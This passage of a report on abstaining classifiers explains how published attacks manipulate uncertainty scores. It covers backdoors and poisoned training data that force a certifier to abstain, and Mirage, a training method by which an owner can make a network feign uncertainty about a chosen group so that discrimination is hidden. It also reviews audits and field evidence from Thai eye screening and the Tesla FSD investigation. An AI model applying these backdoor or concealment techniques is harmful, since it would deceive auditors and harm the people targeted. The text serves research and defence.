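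Unfamiliar images are a better target, because every answer to them is wrong. Ledda and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, tested them on 600 CIFAR-10 images mixed with 900 unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100, and altered only the unfamiliar images. Without an attack, the uncertainty scores separated the two groups adequately. As the limit on pixel changes rose towards 8/255, networks using several of the scores began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. A score based on distance from each class's centre also deteriorated quickly under small changes.

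Their experiments give another reason why an attack is easier when it leaves the label unchanged. Attacks that also tried to change the label first raised uncertainty as the image approached the boundary between two classes, and lowered it only once the image was well past that boundary. Attacks that reinforced the existing label lowered uncertainty from the start.

Ledda and colleagues found deep ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested, which seems to contradict Galil and El-Yaniv. At a limit of 8/255, attacks reduced the variance among an ensemble's predictions to about one-millionth, compared with about one ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout. But Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks and measured how well the scores ranked right and wrong answers, not variance. The 8/255 limit is also six times the 0.005 at which Galil and El-Yaniv's ensembles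 had already lost most of their advantage. An ensemble probably protects somewhat against very small changes but little against larger ones.

### Overloading the fallback

Underconfidence attacks create work for whoever handles the abstentions. Ledda and colleagues described these attacks in 2023 but did not test them. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021), Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz had already forced abstentions by interfering with training.

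The attacked system uses a network verifier, or certifier, which tries to prove for each image that no change up to a given size could alter the label. The system answers only if the proof succeeds, and otherwise passes the image to a fallback, such as a person or a simpler program. An attacker cannot make a sound certifier prove something false, but can make its proofs fail.

The attack plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular mark, in this case a small white square in the corner of the image. The network behaves normally on images without the mark. An attacker who supplies the finished network can train this response into it. An attacker who can only contribute training data adds marked images with inconsistent labels, so the network never learns a stable answer for marked images, and its scores for different labels are too close for the certifier to prove anything.

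For an MNIST network with ordinary training, adding 1% of poisoned images cut the share of marked digits that the certifier could approve from 88.3% to 3.5%. The share for unmarked digits hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor. In their abstract, Lorenz and colleagues attribute a fall of up to 95 percentage points to 1% of poisoned data, but that figure comes from a test in which the attacker controlled training. In that test, the share of marked digits approved fell from 94.8% to zero, while the network still labelled 98.6% of them correctly.

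When the share of marked images that the system answers falls from 88.3% to 3.5%, it abstains on 96.5% of them instead of 11.7%, about eight times as many. If one image in ten carried the mark, the overall abstention rate would rise from about 12% to 20%. People assigned to handle the abstentions would fall behind, while a simpler program would keep up but make more mistakes.

When a network is trained to make certification easier, an attack that would otherwise force abstentions can instead produce wrong answers that the certifier approves. Lorenz and colleagues poisoned five such networks, each trained for a different size of input change. At the largest size, the certifier still approved 93.6% of marked digits. But the five networks labelled only 8.8% of marked digits correctly on average, so most of those approved answers were wrong. This kind of certificate guarantees only that small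 changes to the input will not alter the label, which may itself be wrong.

The attack also worked on photographs of German traffic signs, where it cut the share of marked signs that the certifier approved from 83.0% to 40.8% for a network trained for certification. For a larger network, the certifier could not approve any answers at a limit of 0.01, even without an attack, so such a system would have sent every sign to the fallback.

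Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors. In one poisoned MNIST network, removing three-quarters of the units in one layer raised the share of marked digits that were approved from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for unmarked digits. Two detection methods found nothing, because this backdoor does not push images towards any one class. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that a guaranteed limit on how often an attacker can force an abstention would help.

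### An owner who abstains on chosen people

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) shows that an owner can train a network to be uncertain about a chosen group of people, using a method called Mirage. A lender could use that uncertainty to justify sending applicants from the group through a long manual review, rather than openly rejecting them and risking a discrimination claim.

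Mirage trains the network normally on most images. For the chosen group, it trains the network to spread its probabilities almost evenly over the classes, with a small lead for the right one. With C classes and a lead of ε, the target probability for the right class is ε + (1 − ε)/C. If there are 20 classes and ε is 0.15, the right class gets 19.25% and every other class gets 4.25%. The network still predicts the right label, but almost any confidence threshold would reject the prediction.

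In two tests, Mirage barely changed accuracy on the chosen group, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong. In the first test, a network sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad classes, and the chosen group was willow trees, which make up 1% of the images. Accuracy on willows was 91.98% before Mirage and 92.15% after it. In the second, a network estimated people's ages from photographs, and the chosen group was white men. Accuracy for them went from 61.68% to 61.75%.

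The proposed audit, Confidential Guardian, looks for answers that are right much more often than their confidence suggests. The auditor supplies a labelled reference set, and the audit compares average confidence with accuracy within each band of confidence. The network fails if any gap exceeds a set tolerance. The owner can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the results come from the network without revealing its weights. At the confidence level that Mirage targeted, the gap was 58 percentage points in the willow test and 33 in the age test.

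The calibration error in the willow test, averaged over all confidence levels, rose from 6.6% to 18.2%. Changing the confidence of only the willows, which were 1% of the images, could move this average by at most two percentage points, so either Mirage also changed the confidence of other images or the reference set contained extra willows. A more careful owner might raise the average error much less.

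The reference set must also contain enough people from the group the owner has singled out. Suppose 100 reference images have a confidence of about 19%. If 90 are ordinary images that the network gets right 19% of the time, and 10 come from the chosen group, where its accuracy is 92%, overall accuracy is 26%. That is only seven percentage points above the confidence, compared with 73 if all 100 images came from the chosen group. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they removed more of the group from the reference set. An auditor who does not know which group to suspect has to collect data on many groups.

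Failing the audit does not prove bad intent, because networks trained in good faith can be badly calibrated too. The proof is also slow for image networks and requires a lot of communication. For the age network, Rabanser and colleagues estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per reference image on a laptop, so an audit with 1,000 images would take almost four days. For their networks that used tables of personal data, each proof took less than a second.

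### Whether adversarial training helps

Adversarial training makes labels harder to flip, but results differ on whether it protects confidence scores. Galil and El-Yaniv tested one adversarially trained network and found no significant gain, though their figures show a benefit when the changes to the input are very small. An attack with full access to the network and a change limit of 0.0005 raised the average selective risk to 14.5% for this network and 29.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. At a limit of 0.005, the risks were 57.0% and 55.3%, so the advantage had disappeared.

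Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from 23 adversarially trained networks. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally probable. They attacked each image twice, once to raise the entropy and once to lower it, and recorded the difference. The average difference was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 CIFAR-10 networks, where the maximum entropy is 2.3, and between 1.3 and 2.3 for eight ImageNet networks, where the maximum is 6.9. They consider the result for the remaining network unreliable, because its design can defeat this kind of attack without making the network safe.

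However, a narrow range does not make a score useful. A constant score would be immune to these attacks but could not separate right answers from wrong ones. The CIFAR-10 network with the narrowest reliable range was badly underconfident, with a gap of 39 percentage points between its accuracy and its confidence.

The theoretical argument in the 2024 paper has a similar weakness. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues show that adversarial training makes a two-class network less confident. If the true probability of a class is z and an attack can shift the network's prediction by β, the best prediction is z − β(2z − 1). With β = 0.2, a network that should be 95% confident reports 77%. They argue that this leaves an overconfidence attack more room to raise the network's confidence. But an engineer who wanted the same acceptance rate would lower the threshold to match.

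Their tests on unfamiliar images are more informative because they measure whether entropy ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones. They mixed images from ten CIFAR-100 classes into the CIFAR-10 test data for six networks, and attacked only the unfamiliar images. Without an attack, a random unfamiliar image had higher entropy than a random familiar one 82% to 84% of the time. Attacks with changes of up to 8/255 lowered this to between 64% and 68% for five networks and to 35% for the sixth, which is worse than guessing. Changes of the same size had reversed the ranking for several ordinary networks in the 2023 experiments by Ledda and colleagues. Adversarial training therefore seems to limit the damage in most cases, but a threshold set on unaltered images would still accept many more unfamiliar images under attack than without one.

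### Counting the cost of needless abstentions

A defence that abstains on slightly altered inputs can score well on robustness tests and still be easy for an attacker to force into abstaining. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) found this in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* with CCAT, an earlier defence that combines adversarial training with a confidence threshold. On MNIST, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits. By Tramèr's definition, which counts every abstention on an altered image as a success, it was robust on 75.5% of digits when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.4. But for 99.3% of the digits, changing pixel values by at most 0.02 was enough to make it abstain.

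Chen and colleagues proposed stratified rejection losses, which penalize rejecting a slightly altered image more than rejecting a heavily altered one. One version sets the penalty for rejection at (1 − r/ε)^t, where r is the size of the change, ε is the largest change the attacker can make and t controls how quickly the penalty falls as r grows. With t = 2, the penalty is 1 for rejecting an unaltered image and 0.25 for rejecting one altered by half the limit. The penalty for a wrong answer is always 1. For each image, the attacker looks for the change that gives the system the highest penalty.

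Chen and colleagues use these losses to evaluate defences, not to train them. Their defence adds a consistency check to an adversarially trained network. The system abstains if a search finds an image close to the input that the network labels differently, as in Tramèr's construction of a detector from a robust classifier.

Suppose the network labels every unaltered image correctly, each image is at least 3ε/4 from the nearest boundary between classes, and the system abstains within ε/4 of a boundary. The system still answers correctly after any change smaller than ε/2. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker must move the image across a boundary and more than ε/4 beyond it, which takes a change of more than ε.

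The table gives the average cost on CIFAR-10, as a percentage of the maximum. The last two columns charge the full cost for rejecting any image altered by up to 5% of the attacker's limit, and nothing for rejecting images altered more than that:

| Defence | Limit 8/255, no charge for rejecting altered images | Limit 8/255, small changes charged | Limit 16/255, small changes charged |
|---|---|---|---|
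| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% | 89.5% |
| CCAT | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training with the consistency check | 43.3% | 43.3% | 82.9% |

Penalizing abstention on slightly changed images makes CCAT's result much worse but barely affects the other methods' results. The consistency check does best, but an attacker could still cause the full penalty on 43% of images at 8/255 and 83% at 16/255. Chen and colleagues combined several attacks, including some designed against their own defence, and a better attack could raise these figures. The check also takes ten search steps per image, each with a forward and backward pass through the network.

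On MNIST, when Chen and colleagues used the gradually falling cost with t = 2, the average cost was 13.3% with the check and 9.7% with a plain confidence threshold. The check did worse because it rejected heavily altered digits, and this version of the cost still penalizes many of those rejections.

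## Evidence from systems in use

Even without an attacker, software may reject many of a clinic's photographs if they are worse than those the developers used, leaving staff to deal with the patients. Software can also fail in the opposite way, by continuing to work with poor images without warning anyone. Eye screening in Thailand shows how serious the first problem can be, and an American investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software concerns the second.

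### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Screening requires a photograph of the back of the eye and someone who can read it. According to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*, Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry aims to screen 60% of these patients each year. That is 2.7 million people, or 13,500 per specialist. If software rejected the photographs of 1% of them and specialists had to examine those patients, each specialist would have 135 extra cases a year, or 2,700 if the software rejected 20%.

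Google tested a deep-learning system in 11 Thai clinics, where Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the work and interviewed nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Nurses assessed each photograph before sending it to an ophthalmologist. The study found that their ability to do this varied, and that social and environmental conditions in the clinics affected both their work and the system's performance. A benchmark would not reveal these effects, but interviews cannot establish how many accepted photographs the software misread.

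A larger trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, enrolled patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Clinics referred 2,412 of the 7,651 eligible patients (31.5%) for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight or ungradable images. This total combines abstentions with detected disease, so it does not give the acceptance rate. If clinics referred every patient with ungradable images, the system could have given a result for anywhere between 68.5% and nearly all of the patients.

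Retinal specialists in the trial checked every image, including those the software had graded, so they could catch errors the software made with high confidence. Most deployments lack this safeguard, and a clinic that uses it saves none of the specialists' time. Against a reference standard set by specialists, the system's accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%.

An earlier Thai study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 gradable images. Because it covered only gradable images, it cannot show how often a clinic would get no answer. Two clinics could have the same accuracy on gradable photographs, but if 5% of photographs were ungradable at one and 30% at the other, the second would need six times as many repeat photographs or referrals for the same number of patients.

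### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras to see the road and that a human driver must supervise. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and to warn the driver. The system abstains by giving this warning, and the driver is the fallback.

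In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into four crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD) in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected defect broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, NHTSA had narrowed it to a failure to detect a degraded view and warn the driver, so the investigation now centres on how the system decides when to abstain.

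The March notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes and an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA has not concluded that the system is defective, but it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

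The timing matters because a driver, unlike a pathologist, has only seconds to take over. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and fog hides a stopped vehicle until it is 60 metres away. A system that waits for the vehicle to appear leaves the driver two seconds. If the driver needs five seconds to notice the warning and stop safely, the system has to respond to the fog, before the vehicle is visible. The usual definition of selective risk would count a warning one second before impact as an abstention, even though it would be useless to the driver.

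### Tesla's response

One of the nine crashes was a fatal collision on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

That is modest support for the update, because an effect on an incident could mean an earlier warning that would not have prevented the crash, and Tesla did not identify a possible effect in the other six. If engineers also used any of the nine crashes to design the update, the result would overstate how well it works on new ones. NHTSA says its concerns extend to the updated detector, but in March it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. It planned to examine six more recent incidents.

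According to NHTSA, Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. If so, that would address one of the three conditions in the investigation, leaving fog and dust. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with ordinary radar, because radar made the combined signal noisier. He conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said none existed when Tesla made the decision.

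Outsiders can check little of Tesla's evidence. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the answers it had marked secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles. A later response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) concerns data on eight incidents. The finding about three crashes in nine is public only because NHTSA summarized it. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment when NHTSA upgraded the case, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

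### The threshold for warning a driver

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. Several of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), cover what an engineer would need to judge any abstention rule:

| Information requested | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Correct warnings, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detector | How well each version separates clear views from degraded ones |
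| Numbers of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data | Whether Tesla developed and tested the detector on conditions like those in the crashes |
| The confidence threshold for each alert, and whether photon counting led Tesla to change the detector's thresholds | Whether Tesla reset the detector after changing the images it receives |
| Delays between an obstruction appearing, the system recognising it and the driver getting an alert | Whether drivers had time to respond |
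| Monthly mileage in each driving mode | How much driving the crashes should be compared with |

The request about photon counting concerns a shift that the manufacturer may have caused. New camera processing, like a new scanner in a laboratory, can make an old threshold unsuitable.

NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and the needless braking they cause, and whether the changes had led to more misses. False alarms can far outnumber correct warnings when poor visibility is rare, which creates pressure to reduce them. Suppose the cameras have a badly degraded view in 100 out of 100,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 90% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others produces 90 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so only about one warning in 12 is real. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 100 but catch only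 60% of the degraded minutes, raising the number of misses from 10 to 40.

A manufacturer can also make an alert less intrusive without changing the threshold. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any tests of how this affected drivers' ability to recognize that they needed to intervene. Such a change would not affect the detector's measured accuracy, even if more drivers missed the alert.

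Drivers may also pay less attention if they expect the system to cope. NHTSA asked Tesla to assess 15 public statements, including the company's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another was Musk's statement that FSD can operate in all conditions, which he made in reply to a post with a video that described it as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Based on the circumstances of the nine crashes, NHTSA suggests that drivers may not have known that the system's view was impaired or that they had to step in, but this does not establish that the statements influenced them.

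The requests also cover an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but the contents are not public and the title is weak evidence for that.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the records of individual crashes, the alert thresholds and the effects of reducing false alarms. The counts of correct warnings and misses were still due on 12 August.

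### From incidents to error rates

The nine crashes show what can happen when a warning comes too late, but not how often the detector fails. A driver who got a timely warning and took over would leave no crash report, so the record leaves out the successes. Some failures may be missing too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The relevant denominator is the number of times the cameras' view was degraded while FSD was in use, so the figure of 3.2 million vehicles doesn't help much.

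The crashes are also not evidence for or against the mathematical guarantees for selective classifiers. NHTSA's documents describe alerts and thresholds, but no statistical limit on how often the detector may miss a degraded view. The Thai trial measured accuracy but did not test a guaranteed limit on selective risk. To test a guarantee in the field, researchers would need to set such a limit before deployment and obtain true labels for a random sample of the accepted images.

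Rechecking a random sample takes far less work than checking every image, as the Thai trial did, but it takes longer to give a precise error rate. Suppose a laboratory's software labels 500 slides a week and a pathologist rechecks a random 25 of them. After ten weeks, the software has labelled 5,000 slides, and the pathologist has checked 250 and found, say, ten errors. The observed selective risk is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%, so the laboratory still could not tell whether the software was exceeding a guaranteed limit of 3%.

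Refusals are much quicker to count because counting them requires no true labels, but they are hard to interpret after a change of equipment. If a clinic installs a new camera and the acceptance rate rises from 80% to 90%, the photographs may be better, the software may be overconfident on the new images, or the clinic's patients may have changed. Photographing the same patients with both cameras would rule out the last explanation. A specialist would have to read a sample of the accepted images from each camera to choose between the other two.
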